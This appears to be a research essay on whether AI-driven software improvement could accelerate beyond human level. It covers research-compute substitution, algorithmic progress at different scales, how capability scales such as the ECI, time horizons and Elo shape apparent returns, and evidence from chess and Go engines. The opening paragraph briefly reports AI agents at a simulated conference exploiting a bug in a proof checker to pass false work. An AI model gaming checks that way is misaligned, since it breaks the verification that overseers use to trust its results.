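In mathematics, programs such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, and they work just as well when no person could have found the proof. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) rebuilt the matrix multiplication proof from its 592 files of code and ran it through two separate checking programs, one in C++ and the other in Rust. A second checker is a good defence against the kind of bug that the agents at the simulated conference exploited, because a false proof would have to pass both.

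But a checker cannot show whether a statement is worth proving or means what people think it means. OpenAI's paper also contained a result about how hard it is to find repeated items in a list. The Lean version covered one kind of network but not ordinary logic circuits, so *Go Check Yourself* proved the connection between them separately.

Much of AI research is closer to mathematics than to running a company, because its results are easier to check. An experiment can show whether a change lets a model reach the same prediction error with less compute, regardless of whether the researcher was a person or a superhuman AI. The evaluation problem should therefore slow efficiency research only a little. It is a bigger obstacle to judging whether a new model is wiser, or better at planning a decade of research.

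Genewein and colleagues suggest measuring these broader abilities with open-ended goals, such as general scientific progress. For example, we can test whether a new drug works however clever its designer is. But such results arrive slowly and rarely, so each round of improvement would take much longer. Returns above human level could therefore stay high where tests are quick and fall where the only reliable tests are slow.

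### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. This would limit a software intelligence explosion if thinking and experiments are complements, because extra thinking would soon stop helping without more experiments. If they are substitutes, enough careful thought can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Whitfill and Wu combine research labour L and research compute K into a single quantity of research effort:

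F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, not between research tasks. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if below 1. The table gives research effort when compute stays at 1 and the two inputs have equal weight.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
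| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

With σ at 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers would less than double research effort. An explosion would then require discoveries to make later ones so much easier that a fixed team of people could keep speeding up its progress without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the condition is stricter because only labour's share of research effort grows.

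To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. If H is the number of staff, w their wage and p the price of compute, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible will follow

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, compute per researcher rises by only 41 per cent, so the company spends a smaller share of its budget on compute. If σ is 2, compute per researcher quadruples and the share rises. The σ estimated from the companies' behaviour was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

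The second version of the model counts experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers often need to test an idea on something close to the largest current models, and those models keep growing. If research compute and the largest training run both grow tenfold, a laboratory can run no more of these experiments than before. Measured this way, experiments have become more expensive relative to staff, but companies have kept paying for them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. Negative values make no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

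| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated another way | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two versions give different results whichever data are used. The estimates for experiments always indicate complements, while those for raw compute mostly indicate substitutes. However, a different way of calculating prices lowers σ for raw compute to 0.89, just inside the range for complements (σ below 1).

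Both versions depend on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the second version, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The true proportion may also be very different. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and the other 90 per cent on experiments and other work that never reached a public product.

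### Getting more from each experiment

Even if thinking and experiments are complements, a fixed stock of chips need not mean a fixed number of useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu write the number of near-frontier experiments as

E = x × research compute / training compute

where x measures how well researchers can learn from small tests. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, x is 1,000. They treat x as constant, which makes sense if AI is no better than people at interpreting small tests. If superhuman researchers were better at it, x would rise and the shortage of compute would ease as AI moved further above human level.

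The estimates cannot show whether this would happen, because they assume all researchers are equally good. They measure what happened when companies hired more people, and companies have never been able to hire people far better than the best in the field.

Better algorithms could also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Suppose a laboratory stops enlarging its models and tries to reach the same ability with less and less compute. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Research effort then doubles even if the two inputs are perfect complements, and the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1. This works only if the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed per AI researcher. The strategy also postpones the hardest tests, since the laboratory would learn little about methods that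 work only in larger models.

A compute bottleneck would probably appear at about the time AI reached human level in research, because the number of researchers would then jump while the number of chips stayed the same. The cause would be the number of researchers, so a large enough team of human experts with the same chips would hit it too. On a graph, however, it could look as if greater intelligence had stopped helping.

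### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Growth models usually assume that a better algorithm is equally useful at every scale, so one that halves the cost of a small training run also halves the cost of a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain a widely used estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

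Researchers replaced the modern components of a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The modern components and the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects gives a factor of 21.7.

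Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high prediction error, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. They extrapolated these trends to the largest training runs of 2023.

| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
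| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on training scale account for 88 per cent of the total. For small training runs, the same decade of research may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years.

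This is a problem for estimates of r, because some of the measured growth in efficiency may come from growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers, all of the same design but each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to the LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

In Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the findings, efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Since r is growth in efficiency divided by growth in research effort, using the lower rate would multiply r by 0.44, reducing an r of 1.2 to about 0.5. That is probably too large a correction for a leading laboratory, whose fixed stock of chips would still allow very large training runs. But a laboratory that could not keep moving to larger scales would lose one source of its past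 progress. Davidson and Houlden use a factor of 9/16 to try to allow for the same effect.

Cunningham and colleagues also give an extreme example. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, T the training compute and C the resulting capability:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000 or a million, leaves C at 10,000. The elasticity of capability to algorithms is 1 until A reaches 100 and zero above that, so self-improvement stops abruptly. If A is already 1,000 and the laboratory then gets ten times as much compute, C jumps to a million.

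Returns start to fall when algorithms need more compute than is available. That could happen while AI is still worse than people or long after it has passed them, and a laboratory with more chips would reach that point at a higher level of capability.

### How strong the scale effect is

The experiments used models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, and the figure of 352 depends on extending a trend far beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is sensitive to the slope for LSTMs. Few people have studied how to train LSTMs at large scale, so better training settings might have narrowed the gap.

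Historical data suggest otherwise. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested whether newer algorithms had changed the rate at which models improve with scale, and found almost no effect. But that analysis compared published models, and better algorithms and larger training runs arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Experiments can separate them, but so far only in small models. There is therefore stronger evidence that a scale effect exists than there is for its size.

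It also weakens one argument for a constant elasticity. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, have risen by roughly equal amounts each time training compute has multiplied by a given factor. Cunningham and colleagues infer that capability probably responds just as steadily to better algorithms. They point out that this inference fails if algorithms and compute are not interchangeable. The steady rise would then describe only the effect of buying more chips, whereas a software intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms without more chips.

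The best reply is that researchers found algorithms suited to large training runs because their training runs were getting larger. Nobody had much reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute, although university laboratories with small budgets do so to some extent. If the number of chips stopped growing, AI researchers could turn to that problem, which would be an example of what economists call directed technical change.

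Cunningham and colleagues add that a laboratory short of compute could not have tested algorithms designed for far larger runs, which would explain why no one has a stock of excellent methods ready for bigger computers. Their reply is plausible, but they offer no measurement to support it. Nobody knows how many good algorithms for a fixed scale remain undiscovered, and the slower progress at small scale could mean either that few people have looked or that there is less to find.

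### Whether acceleration can last

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), whom Genewein and colleagues cite, objects that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. Growth is hyperbolic when r stays above 1, and would mathematically reach infinity in a finite time. In practice, other limits normally slow it long before then, producing an S-shaped curve.

The assumption is strong because r must stay above 1 for about 37 doublings for software to improve by 11 orders of magnitude at an accelerating pace. Any one of the obstacles in this section could end the acceleration before then. If each doubling had a 5 per cent chance of ending it permanently, the chance of it lasting through all 37 would be about 15 per cent.

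Most current forecasts do not need acceleration to last that long. In Davidson and Houlden's model it always ends, but an S-shaped curve can flatten out far above human level. They cite an estimate by Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might give a laboratory 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast. The gap in ability between these researchers and the best human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one. If the limits of software are 11 orders of magnitude away, a millionfold increase, which is six orders of magnitude, is only a little over halfway there.

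Genewein and colleagues also question how much it matters that research gets harder. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months, at no extra cost per unit of effective compute. With a fixed stock of chips and efficiency growing threefold a year, the same increase would take a little over two and a half years.

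This comparison understates the problem, because chip research took about half a century to become 18 times harder. An AI workforce that improved software much faster would also use up the easier ideas sooner, and would still have to wait for its experiments. A sudden increase in researchers would produce a burst of progress, but how long it lasts depends on whether the workforce keeps growing faster than the problems get harder.

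## Whether the measuring scale creates the bend

Capability has no natural unit, so the shape of a returns curve depends partly on the scale. Test scores, task lengths and rankings all put a better model above a worse one, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. Stretching some parts of the vertical axis and squeezing others can make a steadily rising curve straighten, steepen or flatten. An apparent change in returns at human level could therefore come from the scale and not from AI research.

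Accuracy on a test is a simple example. Suppose each new model takes the same amount of research, and accuracy rises like this.

| Accuracy | Gain in percentage points | Change in results | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | | | |
| 12.5% | 6.25 | successes double | 0.76 |
| 25% | 12.5 | successes double | 0.85 |
| 50% | 25 | successes double | 1.10 |
| 75% | 25 | errors halve | 1.10 |
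| 87.5% | 12.5 | errors halve | 0.85 |
| 93.75% | 6.25 | errors halve | 0.76 |

Measured in percentage points, returns grow until accuracy reaches 50 per cent and then shrink, so they seem to peak at human level if competent people score 50 per cent. But returns would look constant up to that point if we counted doublings of successes, and constant after it if we counted halvings of errors. The last column uses the logarithm of the odds (successes per failure), which makes the steps more even.

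A small gain in accuracy can also be very useful. Going from 90 to 99 per cent adds 9 points, while going from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds only 0.9. But if a job has many steps and one mistake ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 90, 99 or 99.9 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing about 7, 69 or 693 steps respectively. Returns therefore rise steeply when measured by the length of job the AI can finish, even though they fall steeply in percentage points.

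### Sudden abilities

Researchers had a similar dispute about much weaker models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If the jumps were real, a smooth returns curve fitted to small models would fail to predict what larger ones could do.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) attributed sudden jumps in models' test results to the scoring. Many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model's chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right rises from 60 to 70, 80 and 90 per cent, its share of completely correct answers rises from 0.6 to 2.8, 11 and 35 per cent. With partial credit, many of the sudden jumps became gradual improvements.

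Later findings support parts of both views. Du and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's prediction error falls below a threshold, even with smooth scoring. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found that the jumps gradually disappear if models first train on the kind of task in the test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Schaeffer's group showing that the predictability of benchmark results depends on the metric.

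Scoring without partial credit is sometimes the right choice, and whether progress is sudden depends on which output matters. A program with one wrong line may not run, so a sudden rise in the share of working programs matters to the people who need them, even if the underlying skill improved smoothly.

### Time horizons and human rankings

On METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this single update would have added more capability than all previous AI research. On a logarithmic scale, it added only 1.3 doublings. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm to put time horizons on an "approximately linear scale". This is sensible for drawing a trend, but it doesn't show that every doubling is an equal improvement.

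The time horizon also behaves strangely near human level because it is measured in skilled human working time. A task that no person can finish has no length on this scale. An AI that could do everything people can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite horizon. If AI reaches that point at some finite date, its horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially, even if its underlying skill improves steadily.

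Human standard deviations have a different problem, because they are equal steps only by convention. They come from ranking people and fitting the ranks to a normal curve, as IQ tests traditionally do. Someone who rises from the average to one standard deviation above it overtakes 34 per cent of the population, but only 14 per cent with the next standard deviation and 2 per cent with the third.

Among eight billion people, the best would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the average. Nobody ranks higher than that, so the size of any further step depends entirely on the modeller's formula. The AI Futures Model assumes that each standard deviation of research taste multiplies the value of research by the same factor. That could be a fair description of people, but above the best person the assumption also defines what a standard deviation is.

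### Building the Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark covers only a small part of the capability scale, because weak models all score zero on a hard benchmark and strong models all score close to 100 per cent on an easy one. Ho and his co-authors combined many benchmarks by adapting item response theory, a method for comparing students who have taken different exams. Their method became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

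The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C−D)))

A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Researchers can compare benchmarks by looking at models that have taken several of them. If the same models do well on one and badly on another, the second is harder. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that the index has since grown to 41 benchmarks.

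Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 points. WeirdML tests machine-learning tasks and ARC-AGI tests visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same ten-point rise in the ECI adds 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 47 on the other.

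The scale's position and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But it warns that other things people care about may not change linearly with ECI points.

This linearity comes from the formula, and the benchmark results cannot confirm it. If capability is instead measured as B = e^C, and ln B replaces C in the formula, every expected score stays the same, so no benchmark result could favour C over B. Yet a model series that gains the same amount of C every year gains a larger amount of B each year.

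Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent. The line fitted the scores about as well, accounting for 86.8 per cent of their variation compared with 86.4 per cent for the curve. On the S-shaped curve, going from 88 to 98 per cent takes as much added capability as going from 50 to 88 per cent, while on the straight line it takes about a quarter as much. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of this choice on the overall trend, since a model near the top of one test is usually in the middle of another.

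Human level is not a single point on the ECI either. Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many language models have done well on the science questions and struggled with the puzzles. It would therefore be hard to attribute a bend at a particular ECI score to AI overtaking people.

### A straight line against compute

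The ECI uses no information about training compute or release dates, so its nearly straight rise with the logarithm of compute is a real regularity. Cunningham and colleagues treat this rise as evidence that the elasticity of capability is constant.

They define capability as C = e^ECI, so each additional ECI point multiplies C by the same factor. The slope of the line is then the elasticity of capability to training compute, which they put at about 6.5. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, whether a model starts at 100 or 150. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency, ε(C,A), is also about 6.5 at every level.

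A constant elasticity matters because capability accelerates only if the loop condition still holds after adding a term for the superelasticity, s:

r × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) + s / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A)) > 1

The superelasticity, s, is negative if each further gain in efficiency raises capability by a smaller percentage. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that s is close to zero, because a straight line has no curvature.

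The value of s depends on the definition of capability. The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If capability is e^ECI, its growth rate is constant. If capability is the ECI itself, growth falls from 10.8 per cent a year at 130 points to 8.8 per cent at 160, and s is slightly negative. A scale that stretched the upper end further than e^ECI does would make s positive. The straight-line rise in ECI therefore supports constant returns only on the e^ECI scale.

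The evidence that the line is straight is also limited. To find the effect of compute alone, Ho and colleagues compared models with the same algorithms and data. They had only three such families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, each with four models. On their original scale, the slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. These differ enough that their estimates of yearly progress in algorithmic efficiency range from none to 50-fold.

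The trend within a model family can also look less straight on closer inspection. Meta trained the main Llama 3.1 models on about the same amount of text, so their training compute rises in proportion to their size. On Epoch AI's scores, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters added about 3.2 points per doubling of compute, but from 70 billion to 405 billion added only 1.4. The scores are uncertain enough that the true trend could be a straight line or could bend substantially.

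Comparing models across many families gives more data but counts some of the benefit of better algorithms as a benefit of compute. Ho and colleagues got a slope of 0.22 this way, compared with an average of 0.168 within families. The 6.5 figure also comes from a comparison across models, so it is probably too high. The overall line could stay straight while the returns to compute fell, if better algorithms made up the difference.

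The LLaMA models all score below 130, while the best models had passed 160 by April 2026. The within-family evidence therefore covers none of the range in which AI began to do a substantial share of AI research. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship may not be linear and that they had too little data to test whether algorithmic progress depends on compute scale.

The trend over time also bends. The highest ECI score rose much more slowly before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Ho and colleagues found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, but their method also reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared around the same time. If the index began to give more weight to the skills that were improving fastest, some of the acceleration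 could come from the choice of tests.

### A parameter worth 21 years

The choice of scale can greatly affect forecasts. The AI Futures Model uses time horizons to predict when AI will be able to do all of a laboratory's coding. Its "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is harder or easier than the last. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, changing this parameter alone could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049.

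As a simplified example, suppose the first doubling takes five months, full automation of coding requires 15 doublings, and each doubling takes a fixed multiple of the previous one's time.

| Time for each doubling compared with the last | Time for 15 doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.9 times as long | 3.3 years |
| the same | 6.3 years |
| 1.1 times as long | 13.2 years |

In the first row, the time horizon reaches infinity after 50 months. The three paths are hard to tell apart at the start, because the second doubling takes 4.5, 5 or 5.5 months.

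Thomas Kwa, who wrote the METR note, suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value. The infinite horizon at human level supports this view. Some of the expected acceleration would come from how the time people take on a task relates to its difficulty, rather than from any change in AI research.

Kwa's simpler model, which does not use time horizons, assumes that the share of AI research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Its median forecast is that this share will pass 99 per cent in 2032. On such a curve, if multiplying effective compute by some factor raises the share from 50 to 73 per cent, multiplying it by the same factor twice more raises the share to 88 and then 95 per cent.

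Returns diminish if the output is the share of tasks AI does, which rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95%. But they increase if the output is the speed of research and the remaining human work is the bottleneck. Research then runs at 1/(1 − share) times its normal speed, which rises from 2 times to 3.7, 8.4 and 21 times. A laboratory can measure this speed without a unit of capability, by comparing how long the same project takes with and without AI.

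### Cancelling the unit

The loop condition avoids the need for a unit in a similar way. Capability appears in it twice, first as something that algorithmic efficiency improves and then as something that increases research effort. Replacing C with its square doubles the first elasticity, because a one per cent rise in C is roughly a two per cent rise in C². It also halves the second, because a one per cent rise in C² is only half a per cent of C. The product stays the same:

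ε(R,C²) × ε(C²,A) = ½ε(R,C) × 2ε(C,A) = ε(R,C) × ε(C,A)

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop's strength does not depend on how they scale capability. The same cancellation works for any smooth relabelling that keeps models in the same order, even one that stretches some parts of the scale more than others. For example, suppose ε(C,A) is 6.5 when capability is measured as e^ECI, and each ECI point raises research effort by 10 per cent (an invented figure).

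| Definition of capability | ECI score | Effect of 1% more efficiency on capability | Effect of 1% more capability on research effort | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^ECI | 130 | 6.5% | 0.10% | 0.65 |
| e^ECI | 160 | 6.5% | 0.10% | 0.65 |
| the square of e^ECI | 130 | 13% | 0.05% | 0.65 |
| the square of e^ECI | 160 | 13% | 0.05% | 0.65 |
| the ECI itself | 130 | 0.050% | 13% | 0.65 |
| the ECI itself | 160 | 0.041% | 16% | 0.65 |

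If we use the ECI itself, returns appear to fall as AI improves when we look only at the first link, and to rise when we look only at the second. The scale causes both changes, and they cancel out when the links are combined.

A real change in returns would change the product under all three definitions. If an ECI point raised research effort by 10 per cent at a score of 130 but by 20 per cent at 160, the product would double from 0.65 to 1.3. With r at 1, the loop would be too weak to sustain an acceleration at 130 but strong enough at 160.

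Yudkowsky's k, by contrast, depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If four systems score 1, 2, 3 and 4, each gain equals the last and k is 1. If the same systems are scored 2, 4, 8 and 16, each gain is twice the last and k is 2. A claim that k is below 1 up to human level and above 1 beyond it therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the scale.

The cancellation covers only quantities in the middle of the loop. Algorithmic efficiency is at both ends, so its scale still matters. If efficiency doubles every year, its growth rate is constant, but the growth rate of its logarithm falls. Efficiency has a physical definition, based on the compute needed to reach a fixed result, which gives researchers a reason to prefer measuring efficiency itself over its logarithm. They still have to say which result they mean, because the compute needed may fall faster for some results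 than for others.

There are therefore two ways to test the claim that returns are uniform. One is to check whether the strength of the whole loop stays the same as AI goes from worse than human researchers to better. The other is to compare inputs and outputs in physical units, for example by recording how many chip-hours of research it takes to halve the compute needed for a fixed result, and how many more it takes to halve it again.

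## What games show about passing human level

Board games provide the clearest record of machine performance below and above human level. Programs have gone from playing like beginners to beating every living player, and one rating system covers the whole range. Researchers have also trained many small game-playing programs with different amounts of compute, so they can compare compute with playing strength.

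### How Elo ratings work

Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess players. It turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

In chess, a beginner has a rating of about 800 and an average player about 1,500. The human record is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014.

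A 200-point rating gap means the same expected score between two beginners as between two superhuman programs, but the two gaps may take different amounts of research to open. Ratings are also relative, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction. Comparisons between people and programs are rough unless they play each other often.

Elo is a logarithmic scale. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) assigns each player a strength γ and defines the rating as 400 × log₁₀ γ. A player with twice an opponent's strength has an expected score of two-thirds and a rating 120 points higher. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, the elasticity of strength to compute is constant, and a plot of Elo against the logarithm of compute is a straight line. A change in returns at human level would bend the line at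 that point.

### Chess engines by year

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated chess programs since 1984. The table combines its ratings with a much less reliable estimate for 1957.

| Year | Program | Rating | Average yearly gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1,631 | 31 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 | 58 |
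| 2011 | Deep Rybka 3 | about 3,200 | 60 |
| 2020 | the leading program | 3,558 | 40 |

Chess programs passed the best human in 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The forum post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the date at 2005. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match does not prove a higher rating.

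Chess programs improved about as fast in the five years after 2006 as in the 22 years before, and slowed only later. But the rate before 2006 is uncertain. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) gives MacHack, a program from the mid-1960s, a rating of around 1,500. The top program on the Swedish list in 1984 was rated hardly higher and ran on a 4 MHz processor, so the list probably did not start with the strongest machines of its time. Measured from MacHack, the average gain up to 2006 was only about 34 points a year. So progress either sped up or stayed the same when programs passed the best human, depending on the starting point.

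### Chess engines by compute

Yearly rating gains reflect both better programs and faster computers. In experiments with the chess machine Belle, Ken Thompson found that looking one move further ahead, counting each player's move separately, added about 200 Elo points. Each extra move multiplies the number of positions to examine. If each extra move takes six times as much computing, for example, a tenfold increase in computing adds about 1.3 moves, or 260 points. Steady rating gains therefore required exponential growth in computing power, both below and above human level.

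In 2013, Yudkowsky used computer chess as an example of exponential investment producing linear gains, which is the usual argument for an intelligence fizzle. He also gave evidence that software can be an exception to this pattern. Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher and used a fifth of the computing power.

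Researchers disagree about how much of the progress came from better software. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes only 12 per cent of the improvement in chess to progress independent of computing power. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 50 to 70 per cent to algorithms, based on games between old and new versions of Stockfish, but it covers only superhuman programs and warns that the result may hold only for fast games. Computers and algorithms improved together for decades, so historical ratings alone cannot separate their effects well.

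The two estimates also cover different periods and use different methods, so the contrast is not evidence that software became more important above human level.

### Time spent in the human range

AI Impacts, a research group, measured how long machines took to get from beginner level to the top of the human range in several tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses a lower standard for the video game, a victory over a strong professional.

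| Task | Years to reach beginner level | Years from beginner to the top of the human range | Further years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 | 14 |
| Go | under 19 | over 30 | 3 |
| Draughts | under 10 | about 38 | 13 |
| StarCraft | about 0 | about 21 | 2 |
| Recognising images | over 14 | 3 | 5 |

The last column stops in 2020, except for draughts. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) ends the draughts record in 2007, when researchers worked out how to play perfectly. The image figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), which compares machines with an untrained person and a trained one.

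In the games, machines took decades to cross the range of human ability. This is evidence against the idea that the range is very narrow and machines pass through it almost as soon as they reach it, although image recognition came much closer to fitting that idea.

The human range here starts with beginners, whereas the par-human range starts with competent people. The par-human range is much narrower if competence means a chess rating of 2,000, which is roughly national level. Assuming a straight line between the Swedish ratings for 1984 and 2006, programs reached 2,000 in about 1990 and so took about 16 years to cross the par-human range.

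The times don't measure returns either. Chess programs gained about 2,100 points in the 49 years and about 650 in the following 14, or 43 and 47 points a year. Research effort and computing power grew throughout, so the gain from each unit of either could have fallen even though the yearly gain stayed roughly constant.

### AlphaGo and its successors

The Go programs that DeepMind built between 2015 and 2017 show in more detail what happened as programs passed human level. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated four of them in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by having them play one another. The dates below are when each program played its best-known games or, for AlphaGo Zero, when it was published.

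| Program | Date | Rating | Average monthly gain | Chips used to play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 119 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 112 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 36 | 4 TPUs |

Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* gives Ke Jie's rating as about 3,700, close to AlphaGo Lee's. The programs therefore improved at almost the same monthly rate just before and after they passed the best human. The slowdown came more than 1,000 points higher. This evidence is weak because it rests on only four programs and approximate dates, but it fits the chess record.

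Unlike earlier versions, which started from human games, AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and passed 4,000 Elo points within 72 hours. A larger version reached 5,185 after 40 days.

| Training time | Rating | Gain per day | Gain per doubling of training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | about 3,740 | | |
| 72 hours | over 4,000 | over 170 | over 260 |
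| 40 days | 5,185 | about 30 | about 300 |

Progress per day fell sharply after the third day, but progress per doubling of training time hardly changed. This comparison is rough because the 40-day version had a larger network and the ratings come from games with different thinking times. Silver and colleagues describe learning as smooth throughout.

The same general method then worked in other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that a program called AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training. It overtook the leading program at shogi, or Japanese chess, in under 2 hours and AlphaGo Lee at Go in 8. These times show how fast machines can cross the human range once people have found a good method and can pay for thousands of chips. They don't include the decades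 spent finding that method.

### Scaling studies

Controlled experiments can hold the method fixed and change only the compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. On every board size, the best rating achievable with a given amount of compute was flat at first, then rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and levelled off at perfect play.

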